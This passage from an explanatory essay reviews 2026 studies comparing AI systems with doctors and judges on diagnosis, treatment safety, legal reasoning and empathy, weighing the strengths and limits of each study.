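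Two other 2026 studies found weaknesses in this same skill. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and found them consistently worst at listing the possible diagnoses, and better at making the final diagnosis and managing the patient. Differences in scoring may partly explain the conflict with the Boston results. In Boston, a list earned credit if it included the right disease, which is easier than listing every serious possibility and no implausible ones.

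The second study, *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, tested models on prenatal diagnosis. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right, but on questions built around a patient's history and test results, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician. This is a narrow specialty and a demanding comparison, since most patients never see a chief physician. Still, it is a warning that a model can know the facts of a specialty without using them well.

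In emergency and general internal medicine, a model that is now two years old suggested diagnoses from written records at least as well as experienced doctors. The premise that AI lacks judgement therefore no longer holds for this task in those fields.

### Choosing questions and tests

A doctor seeing a new patient starts without a complete record and must decide what to find out next, when each answer takes time, costs money or causes discomfort. Microsoft built the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) for this problem and published its results in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes it as a layer added to an ordinary language model to make the model act as a panel of clinicians. The panel can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis, and it checks the cost and its reasoning before going ahead.

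In the benchmark, the system had to diagnose more than 300 puzzling published cases. It started each case with a short description of the patient, and a second AI model held the rest of the file and released a finding only when the system asked for it. If the system ordered a test that the real doctors had never run, the second model made up a plausible result.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that Microsoft's MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the benchmark's complex cases and 80% of a separate set of emergency department cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on the complex cases. In 2025, Microsoft had said it was four times as accurate as doctors who could not consult colleagues,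 use textbooks or search the internet. The size of the lead seems to depend a good deal on how the doctors are tested.

Test cases from a medical journal also favour a system that looks for rare diagnoses, because journals choose cases with surprising answers. A system that always suspected something rare would do well on these cases but badly in an ordinary clinic, where it would order unnecessary scans for people with colds. The emergency set partly addresses this problem, but a simulation cannot show whether any patient would have been better off.

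*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, an AI agent developed mainly by researchers in Heidelberg and Dresden, on more common illnesses. The team rebuilt 574 emergency cases from real hospital records. Another AI model played the patient and answered MIRA's questions from the documented history. In a mock hospital computer system, MIRA could also request an examination, order blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs, book surgery and admit the patient.

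MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of the 574 cases. It missed only 2 of 148 cases of appendicitis but was much weaker on pneumonia (72.4%) and urinary infections (77.6%). Doctors then worked through 311 of the cases using the same simulated patient and the same system:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct, out of the same 311 cases |
|---|---|
| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Four board-certified doctors | 78.1% |
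| Six doctors, four of them still in training | 71.1% |

MIRA ordered 51.1% of the blood tests that the real hospital had run, while the board-certified doctors ordered 28.3%. The doctors asked for slightly more imaging, so MIRA's lead didn't come from scanning everyone. But the set-up may have put the doctors at a disadvantage. The mock system offered 246 separate laboratory tests and none of the usual bundles, so a doctor who would normally order a full blood count with one click had to pick out its components, which is tedious for a person but not for software. The interface could account for some of the gap in testing, and perhaps in diagnosis.

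A smaller experiment added time pressure, images and sound. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to a training simulator in which a virtual patient can deteriorate while the player thinks. Across four emergencies, including a stroke and a case of pneumonia, the AI stabilised patients at least as often as medical students had in more than 14,000 earlier attempts. It talked to the patient less than the students did, and less than an emergency physician who played the same cases. Players had little reason to talk to the patient, since they could finish a case without doing so.

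### Getting the story from a real patient

Simulated patients are much easier to interview than real ones. Those used by Ferber and colleagues gave consistent answers to rephrased questions 99.4% of the time, whereas real patients forget, contradict themselves and leave out embarrassing details. The researchers acknowledge this, and argue that any unrealistic tidiness helped the doctors in their study as much as it helped MIRA. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't show how well either would do with a frightened patient who fails to mention a flight because he thinks it is irrelevant.

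*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain were given short medical scenarios and asked to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

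When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and when a chatbot offered several possibilities, they didn't know which to believe. Bean and colleagues also ran the test with simulated users, but the results didn't predict how badly real people would do. This is a reason to doubt conclusions about history-taking drawn from any simulated patient, including MIRA's.

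The participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have been less careful than people with real chest pain. The chatbots were also general models from 2024, and nobody had set them up to conduct a medical interview. A good doctor asks for the relevant facts rather than waiting for patients to volunteer them.

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) has now interviewed real patients. In Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues' *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 people had a typed conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked questions based on the diagnoses it was considering, summarised what it had understood, and invited corrections. Then it suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician. A doctor watched every conversation live and could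 stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but never needed to. The same doctor talked to the patient afterwards and corrected any mistakes.

Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know the source of each list rated AMIE's and the clinicians' about equally good.

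This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can take a usable history from real patients, though these patients were fairly easy to interview. They spoke English, owned a computer, and had a single complaint that clinic staff had already judged not to be an emergency. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. It is weak evidence on whether AMIE matched the clinicians, because the clinic sent them AMIE's transcript and list before they saw the patient. If they read it, some of their good ideas may have come from AMIE. They could also question the patient again. A cleaner comparison would give some clinicians no transcript.

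### Choosing a treatment, and getting there safely

Researchers usually score treatment decisions against a guideline, a panel of experts or what the hospital did. AI tends to do well by these measures. On five written cases about managing patients, the model tested in *Science* had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary reference sources. MIRA requested 53.5% of the operations and other procedures that the real patients had received, while the board-certified doctors requested 38.3%. Its prescriptions also followed guidelines more often than the doctors' did. A doctor who checked its prescribing for 56 patients found no severe drug interactions, no drug prescribed despite an allergy, and no dose unsuited to the patient's kidneys.

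MIRA was also cautious about sending patients home. In 80 constructed cases of pneumonia or a clot in the lung, it never discharged a patient who needed admission, though it admitted some who didn't. But in another test, its diagnostic accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the researchers changed the patient's sex. They call MIRA's performance stable because the drop was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. With only 80 cases, however, the test could easily have missed a real bias.

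Evaluators rated AMIE's treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and less costly. This is unsurprising, since clinicians know which tests their clinic can do this week and what a patient is likely to put up with.

A sensible final plan can also follow dangerous earlier decisions. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases in stages, releasing each piece of evidence only when the real doctors could have known it. At every stage an AI system had to decide on tests, treatment and whether the patient should stay. Another AI model rated the decisions for potential harm, and clinicians rated a sample to correct its figures.

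When AI was tested on 96 heart patients' stays at a Chinese hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. Typically, the AI left out an urgent treatment, such as a drug to prevent clots on the first day, or settled on a diagnosis too soon. The share of such runs was 76.2% for a set of American heart patients and 39.6% for a set of written cases from several specialties.

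These figures count a whole stay as unsafe if it contains one unsafe decision, and the Chinese stays averaged almost five decision points, including the last. If each of four earlier decisions independently had an 18% chance of being unsafe, about 55% of stays would contain at least one. The figures also pool strong and weak systems, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to small medical models that a hospital can run itself, and only the small models were tested on the American records. They cover only AI, so they don't show that doctors would have made safer decisions. The systems with the most accurate final diagnoses did not always make the safest decisions, so accuracy at the end is a poor guide to safety along the way.

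Chen and colleagues also tested what happened when someone caught the first mistake. Rejecting the decision and telling the system to reconsider fixed 24.8% of errors, while explaining the problem and the right action fixed 73.6%. But the system soon made a new potentially unsafe decision after 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the rejections without an explanation.

None of these studies properly tested how well AI systems choose a treatment together with the patient. For the 70-year-old man with early prostate cancer, several treatments can satisfy the guidelines, and the right choice depends on what he most wants to avoid. An AI system could score perfectly on every measure above without finding out what that is. The researchers didn't show AMIE's treatment plans to patients, and MIRA's patient was an AI model repeating a hospital note, so it had no preferences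 to discover.

The studies covered the other parts of judgement unevenly:

| Study | Patients | Taking the history | Diagnosis | Choosing tests | Choosing treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science*, April | 76 real records, plus written cases | No | Yes | Written cases only | Five written cases |
| MIRA | Real records, simulated patient | Simulated only | Eight illnesses | Yes | Yes, against guidelines and records |
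| MAI-DxO | Simulation based on real cases | Simulated only | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMIE | 100 real patients | Yes | Yes | Only within its plan | Plan that patients never saw |
| Bean and colleagues | Volunteers acting out scenarios | Yes | Yes | No | Only what kind of care to seek |
| Chen and colleagues | Real records and written cases | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for potential harm |

The evidence is also geographically limited, since the 76 emergency records, all of MIRA's cases and all of AMIE's patients came from Beth Israel Deaconess or its clinic. A system that does well there might do worse in a rural hospital with different patients and less detailed notes.

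### Noticing that a case does not fit

The table has no column for noticing when a case doesn't fit, because none of these studies measured it directly. The design of the MIRA study also removed many of the cases that would have tested this ability. To build a fair set of emergency cases, the researchers kept only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched their diagnosis at discharge. This is a reasonable way to exclude illnesses that appeared later in the stay, but it also excludes patients who were misdiagnosed at first, such as someone treated for pneumonia for two days before doctors realised it was a clot. Every remaining patient had one of eight illnesses, so MIRA was never tested on a patient with any other condition.

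Diagnostic puzzles from medical journals partly test whether AI can notice an unusual detail that changes the diagnosis, since many of them depend on one. But anyone solving a journal puzzle knows to look for something odd. This is harder on a ward, where the previous thirty patients with the same symptoms may have had nothing unusual about them. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with lupus in a Boston emergency department whom the model diagnosed correctly. One correct diagnosis cannot show how often the model would make another, or how many false alarms it would raise.

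There is some indirect evidence on each side. In the training simulator, Gemini's confidence was well calibrated: diagnoses it gave with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. A system like that could at least alert a doctor to uncertain diagnoses, but this result comes from only four cases, which is far too few to rely on. However, Chen and colleagues found that systems often settled on a diagnosis too soon, which can lead them to miss an exception like the broken leg. Doctors do this too, and Meehl's work suggests that they also see exceptions that aren't there.

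A fairly simple test could show directly whether AI or doctors are better at knowing when to depart from the usual answer. Researchers could take several hundred routine cases, plant one decisive and unexpected fact in each of a few, and give the whole set to doctors and AI without warning either. They would then count the planted facts each side caught and the ordinary cases each side wrongly treated as exceptional. This would cover only facts that appear in the record. Testing for others, such as the smell of alcohol on a patient who denies drinking, would require real patients and an AI system that can examine them.

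## Judgement in law: how AI compares with judges

Judges rarely find out whether they decided a case correctly, whereas doctors often learn within days whether a patient had a clot in the lung. A higher court may disagree with a judge, but that only adds another opinion. Researchers who compare AI with judges therefore have to choose what to measure it against. The choice matters because an AI system can match the law as written while differing sharply from experienced judges.

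In the case of the tenant suing for her $900 deposit, suppose state law gives a landlord 30 days to send a list of deductions, and a landlord who misses the deadline must return everything. This is a rule, and anyone can apply it by checking the dates. The law also lets the landlord deduct for damage beyond "reasonable wear". This is a standard, because somebody has to judge what is reasonable. If a higher court has already held that a coffee stain goes beyond reasonable wear, its ruling is a precedent, which the judge should normally follow. The judge has discretion where the law allows more than one answer, such as when deciding what an eight-year-old carpet was worth.

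If the landlord sent her list on day 33 because she had been in intensive care for two weeks, she would still lose her whole claim under the rule, even if the tenant had ruined the carpet. A judge who excuses the delay is using equity, which means departing from a general rule because applying it would be unjust in a particular case. Her hospital stay is the legal counterpart of Meehl's broken leg, a fact that the people who wrote the rule didn't have in mind.

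Formalist judges apply the legal rule as written, so they would rule against her. Realists hold that judges also weigh fairness, policy and circumstance. Some realists mean this only as a description, while others think judges are right to do it.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested which description fits real judges. They gave 31 American federal judges an appeal adapted from a case at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding crimes against civilians by supporting the forces that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

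Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that required such proof, which favoured reversing the conviction, and the others received one that did not require it. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His character had no obvious bearing on the legal question.

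In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times, 100 times in total. They compared its decisions with those of the judges and with those of 91 students whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested in a later study. The rates below are approximate and are calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o upheld the conviction | Judges did | Students did |
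|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Most of the difference between GPT-4o and the judges is in the top row. When precedent favoured upholding the sympathetic man's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, 60 percentage points more often than the judges. Whether the man was sympathetic made no statistically significant difference to GPT-4o's decisions, whereas the judges were more lenient to the sympathetic man overall.

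GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than this suggests. It upheld about three quarters of the convictions even when precedent favoured reversing them, and the students did better. Posner and Saran suspect the model is biased towards upholding, since appeal courts uphold most decisions and its training text probably reflects that.

The judges upheld more convictions when precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured upholding, which neither formalism nor sympathy explains. This could easily be chance, since the 31 judges were split across four versions, with about eight for each. GPT-4o's 100 runs don't make up for the small number of judges, because they show how consistently one model answers, not how 100 different decision-makers would.

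There are other reasons for caution. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so a strict formalist could have declined to follow them. A judge might also have treated remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent. The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o, so the model had to work from its own summary. Some later models could read the documents in full, and a few of them responded to sympathy, though not always in the defendant's favour. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent model in the study, did not respond to it. In twelve of fourteen further runs of the experiment, mostly with other models, the AI's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

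Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o more like a judge by telling it to take sympathy into account because real judges often do. Sympathy still didn't affect its decisions, and precedent no longer did. When they asked for a realist approach in the top-row version, it upheld the conviction every time and defended the rule with policy arguments.

### A car crash and a cap on damages

Because a war-crimes appeal is unusual, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the comparison in *Silicon Formalism* with a much more ordinary case. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had designed it for *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), a study with 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law, she would receive all of it, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000.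 The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

The answer depends on where the friend is sued. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard is to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the accident and the people involved, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both the woman and the driver lived. They also varied the place of the accident and whether the injured woman or the driver was more sympathetic, which gave eight versions of the case.

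GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and reached the legally correct answer in all 200 runs. The judges were correct in 52% of cases. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges significantly favoured the more sympathetic person.

The figure of 52% makes the judges look worse than they were, because most of the answers counted as wrong came under a legal standard that leaves room for argument about which answer is correct. Ten of the 13 judges who had the Wyoming rule applied it correctly. Of the 48 who had the South Dakota standard, 22 gave the answer that Klerman and Spamann counted as correct. But that standard tells judges to consider where the injury happened as well as where the parties lived, and Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who chose the state of the accident was necessarily wrong.

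The design also makes it hard to say why the judges scored worse there. Wyoming has a rule that points to the place of the accident, while South Dakota has a standard that points to the shared home, so the two states' laws differ in both form and content. Judges may feel freer under standards, or they may find it natural to apply the law of the place where the crash happened.

The judges may also have disliked the cap. The law, as the experiment defined it, called for the cap in 28 of the 61 cases, and judges applied the cap in 19. Two of the three judges who departed from the Wyoming rule did so to avoid the cap, and both openly relied on a public policy exception. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Supreme Court of Kansas struck down the cap because it infringed the right to a jury trial. That doesn't make the judges right about the law they were given, but their unease about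 the cap was not unusual.

Many of the other departures were plain mistakes, though they might look like wise discretion. The driver had moved to South Dakota after the accident, and in 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions that counted as wrong, the judge reasoned as if this meant the two people had never shared a home state. The relevant home state is where each person lived at the time of the crash. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they would probably make fewer such errors in a real case.

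Accuracy varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and GPT-4o scored 90%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it consistently applied the law of the shared home state, which was right under the South Dakota standard but wrong under the Wyoming rule. GPT-4o tended to avoid the cap, as the judges did, but the two most accurate models did not. Even allowing for the weaknesses of this experiment, the premise that AI lacks judgement no longer holds for the best models when they apply settled law to agreed facts on paper.

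### Law or justice, as instructed

Neither experiment included anything like the landlord in intensive care. Katz and Zamir (2026) studied that kind of conflict directly in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they gave short written cases to three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and to laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

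People gave some weight to both the legal rule and the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. A model that behaved this way would rule against the landlord under the first instruction. Under the second, it might excuse a landlord who had no good reason for being late, because it would give the deadline little weight.

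Asking the models for reasons, or giving them precedents, had little effect, though both affected people's decisions. The models became somewhat less formalist when the researchers asked them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, but they remained far more rigid than people. Asking for predictions had worked even less well in the war-crimes case, where GPT-4o forecast in every version that 17 or 18 of 25 judges would uphold the conviction.

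Katz found something similar in contract disputes. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes experiments in which people sometimes gave up their rights, or even shared a loss, when the other party fell into real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

This is the best evidence that AI lacks a part of judgement that judges have. The models could evidently take account of either law or justice, but they failed to weigh one against the other. If a court used such a model, whoever wrote its instructions would decide in advance, for every case, whether law or justice should prevail, which a judge decides case by case. All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But in Posner and Saran's experiments the newest models were among the most formalist, so there is no reason to assume that models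 get better at weighing the two as they improve generally.

### Standards and evidence

Legal standards should be harder for AI to apply than rules, because nobody can look up the answer. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and about 250 people what amount would be reasonable for each of 25 things, such as weeks of delay on a building project or hours of notice before a landlord enters a flat. Another 250 or so people gave the ideal amount instead.

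The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones but varied much less. On notice from a landlord, nearly all the models answered 24 hours, as though the law had set a fixed number. They were also kinder to governments and companies on several questions:

| Question | Median human answer | Median model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
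| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues think the answers to such questions are unlikely to be in the models' training data, but I expect some of them are. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The models may have been recalling rules that most laypeople don't know. That is a different fault from favouring the state, and it may not be a fault in a courtroom. This explanation works less well for the carmaker. The study also compared the models with the public, not with judges, and its questions gave no facts about a particular case, which a judge applying a standard would want to know.

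Judges sometimes consult LLMs about what a word means. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appeals judge who asked an LLM whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Sobel, Grimmelmann and Stein (2026) argue that LLMs are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for interpretive tasks like this.

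In all these studies, the facts are given. In a criminal trial, deciding what happened is often the hardest task, and AI shares at least one human weakness in doing it. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025), Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople read summaries of real criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. They rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last, although the evidence was otherwise the same.

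Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, running each model 720 times under the basic instructions. Both showed the same bias, though it was much smaller in GPT-5.2. Asking for an interim rating halfway through also changed the final one. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully slightly reduced the effect of order. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating made the effect larger, by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

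The models had to answer with only a number, so they might do better if they could write out their reasoning first. A court could also run a model on the evidence in both orders and flag any case where the answers differed, which it can't do with a judge who has already heard the witnesses. But a system that applies the law perfectly can still convict the wrong person if the order of the evidence affects its findings of fact.

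### How much judges disagree

Much of the formalist case for AI rests on how unevenly judges treat similar people. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a 1974 study in which fifty federal judges set sentences for the same hypothetical defendants. The sentences for one heroin dealer ranged from one to ten years in prison. Concern about such gaps led Congress to pass a law in 1984 that produced mandatory sentencing guidelines. The Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, which gave judges back some of their freedom and allowed more room for disparity.

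AI can reduce this kind of variation but doesn't eliminate it. Katz and Zamir found far less of it in the models' decisions than in people's. But when Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 war-crimes runs with settings meant to reproduce the same answers, GPT-4o changed its decision in 24 of them.

Uniformity can also spread a bias and make it harder to notice. When judges interpret "reasonable wear" differently, some tenants are unlucky, but the disagreement is visible and a higher court can settle it. If every court used one model that slightly favoured landlords, all tenants would face the same disadvantage, and there would be no conflicting rulings to reveal it.

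The best-known older evidence that a machine can beat judges concerns bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a statistical model on records from New York, where judges could legally consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. Posner and Saran report that the model predicted this risk much better than judges, and that using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. The 41.9% comes from a simulation, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The model was closer to Meehl's formulas than to an LLM, since it used a few recorded facts to make one prediction.

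Part of the AI's advantage came from judges weighing the seriousness of the charge and public safety, which the law did not allow them to consider. A formalist would say that people went to jail because judges ignored the law. A realist could answer that the law was too narrow and that judges were quietly doing what the public expected. The dispute is hard to settle with more data on flight risk because the two sides disagree about whether flight risk should be the only consideration.

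### Whether departing from the rules is a skill

To formalists, the experiments show that AI decides cases better than judges do. It follows the law regardless of how sympathetic the defendant is, and it leaves changes in the law to legislatures. Realists draw nearly the opposite conclusion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) suggests that departures from strict formalism are "essential features" of judging rather than flaws. Posner and Saran add that legislators cannot foresee every case, so judges who soften a rule may prevent absurd results and help keep the law acceptable to the public.

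Posner's main argument for the realist side is that GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal much as students did. In an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School reported, he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people wouldn't, but this proves less than he thinks. We don't let students be judges because they lack experience of trials, evidence and people. That doesn't mean they are worse than judges at every task. They may do well at following a relevant precedent while ignoring an irrelevant biography.

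Realists tend to defend sympathy and favouritism together, but the deposit case helps to separate them. When the judge excuses the landlord who was in intensive care, sympathy draws attention to a real injustice. If the landlord had simply forgotten the deadline, and the judge excused her because she was a charming retired nurse and the tenant was rude and had a criminal record, that would be favouritism. The judge could write down illness as a reason and apply it to the next landlord who falls ill, but could not decently write down the landlord's charm or the tenant's rudeness and criminal record.

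By this test, the judges' leniency in the war-crimes case looks like favouritism, and GPT-4o's indifference was a strength. Work on a reconciliation commission might well justify a lighter sentence, but it cannot change what the prosecution had to prove. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. The two defendants also differed in nationality, which makes the leniency more troubling.

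Avoiding the damages cap is much harder to defend than excusing a landlord who was too ill to post a letter. The judges who avoided the cap seem to have been moved by the injuries and not by whether they liked the victim, and they could have applied the same reason to anyone badly hurt. But a cap on damages is meant to apply when someone is badly hurt, so these judges were disagreeing with what the legislature had decided, not dealing with a case it had overlooked.

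AI models can also be biased towards some people. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less influenced than people by a person's prestige, but showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been wronged. This could distort a case in which the victim is also the main witness.

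AI has yet to show that it can recognise the few hardships that justify bending a rule and apply the rule strictly otherwise, which is a narrower ability than sympathy in general. Judges don't do this reliably either, but Katz and Zamir's results suggest that the models they tested hardly attempted it.

Posner argues that the models are formalist because they learned the "official story" of law from opinions in which judges present their decisions as following from the rules. This fits the war-crimes results well, because sympathy that judges never write down cannot get into the training text. It doesn't explain why the models fail to balance law and equity. Judges who excuse a late filing usually say why, and the law reports contain many rulings on illness, fraud and honest mistakes, so the models have probably read plenty of examples. The trouble may instead lie in the models' instructions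 or in the further training that developers give them. Developers can change both, so the evidence on equity fits a temporary failure better than a permanent one.

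## Whether a decision-maker needs empathy

A judge who excuses a landlord for having spent two weeks in intensive care has to understand something of what that is like. Many people would call this empathy, and they often say AI should not decide because it lacks empathy. The word covers at least four things, and AI is much better at some of them than at others.

Suppose a 48-year-old man has early bowel cancer that surgery would very probably cure, but he tells his doctor he would rather not have the operation. She may work out that he is afraid of the anaesthetic because his father never woke from one. Psychologists call this cognitive empathy. She may feel some of his fear herself, which is emotional empathy. She may want to help him enough to ring him again on Friday, which is motivational empathy, or compassion. She may also say something kind, but she can express concern without any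 of these three kinds of empathy.

*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* predicts that AI will do quite well at recognising emotions, but argues that current AI lacks emotional and motivational empathy because it does not share anyone's joy or sorrow. AI can express concern, and nearly all the experiments measure this expressed concern.

### How people rate AI's written replies

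The best-known experiment is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), by John Ayers and colleagues. They had ChatGPT answer questions that doctors had already answered for strangers on a Reddit forum. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, clinicians rated the answers to 195 questions without knowing who had written each answer. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', and preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of evaluations. Doctors volunteering in their spare time may not write as warmly as they would to their own patients.

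Later studies mostly found the same thing, but with a smaller difference. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies. Chatbots scored higher on empathy in 13 of them, and human dermatologists scored higher in the other two. In a pooled analysis of the 13 studies with usable data, the average chatbot reply scored 0.87 standard deviations above the average human one (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If someone drew one reply of each kind at random, the chatbot's would seem more empathetic about 73% of the time. The difference in Ayers's study was 1.91 standard deviations, the second largest of the 13.

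In every study the raters judged text, and no rater was the patient who had asked the question. Fourteen of the 15 studies also used untested measures of empathy, often a single question. The other study used an established ten-item questionnaire and found an advantage of only 0.15 for the chatbot, but it covered just four patient emails. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the clinicians', but its brief replies did not score significantly higher. The chatbots' higher empathy ratings are probably due in part to longer replies, which doctors with many messages to answer don't have time to write.

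### What changes when people know it is AI

Raters in these studies usually didn't know which replies came from AI, but patients normally should know. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described emotional situations and received AI-written replies, some labelled as human and others as AI. People found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. Their ratings fell if they suspected that the supposed person had used AI.

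The effect depended on the kind of empathy in the reply. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the label made almost no difference when the reply only showed understanding, but mattered when the reply claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them. Some participants chose to wait for a human to read their story even though they would get no reply. So people seem willing to credit AI with cognitive empathy, but not with the emotional and motivational kinds.

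People can rate an AI's replies as more empathetic than a human's even when they know an AI wrote them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which 691 participants chose between a human and an AI response and were told truthfully which they were getting. They chose the human 57–62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.83 points on a seven-point empathy scale when students had written the human replies. The gap was 0.18 when the human replies came from crisis responders and other writers selected for their empathy, and 0.26 when participants asked about their own lives. The humans in these studies were all strangers, so the results don't show how AI would compare with a doctor the patient has known for ten years.

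Speech and video seem to be harder for AI. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's AI co-clinician with three primary care doctors and two other AI systems in 120 simulated video consultations. Ten junior doctors acted as the patients and scored each consultation. Empathy was among the areas where the primary care doctors outscored the AI co-clinician by the most. But the actors knew when they were talking to a person, which could explain some of the gap. Two actors who played the same case also often ranked the doctors and systems differently on empathy.

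More worryingly, the AI co-clinician stayed polite and articulate even when it left out important questions. In a case of depression, it didn't properly check whether the patient might harm himself. The human doctors became less fluent when they were less sure of a condition, so a patient could get some warning from their manner but not from the AI's.

Evidence from real patients is more limited. Brodeur and colleagues found that the 100 people who typed to AMIE before their clinic appointments reported high satisfaction, but no doctor held the same typed conversations for comparison.

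### Whether feeling guides a doctor's attention

Empathy may also affect what a doctor notices. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that this is why no improvement in AI could replace human empathy in patient care. On this account, a clinician who resonates with a patient's changing emotions can imagine what the moment is like for that patient, and so sees what matters in it. For example, a patient may say with obvious anxiety that her headache kept coming back. If she senses that the doctor has registered the anxiety, she goes on to say what she is afraid of; otherwise she keeps it to herself.

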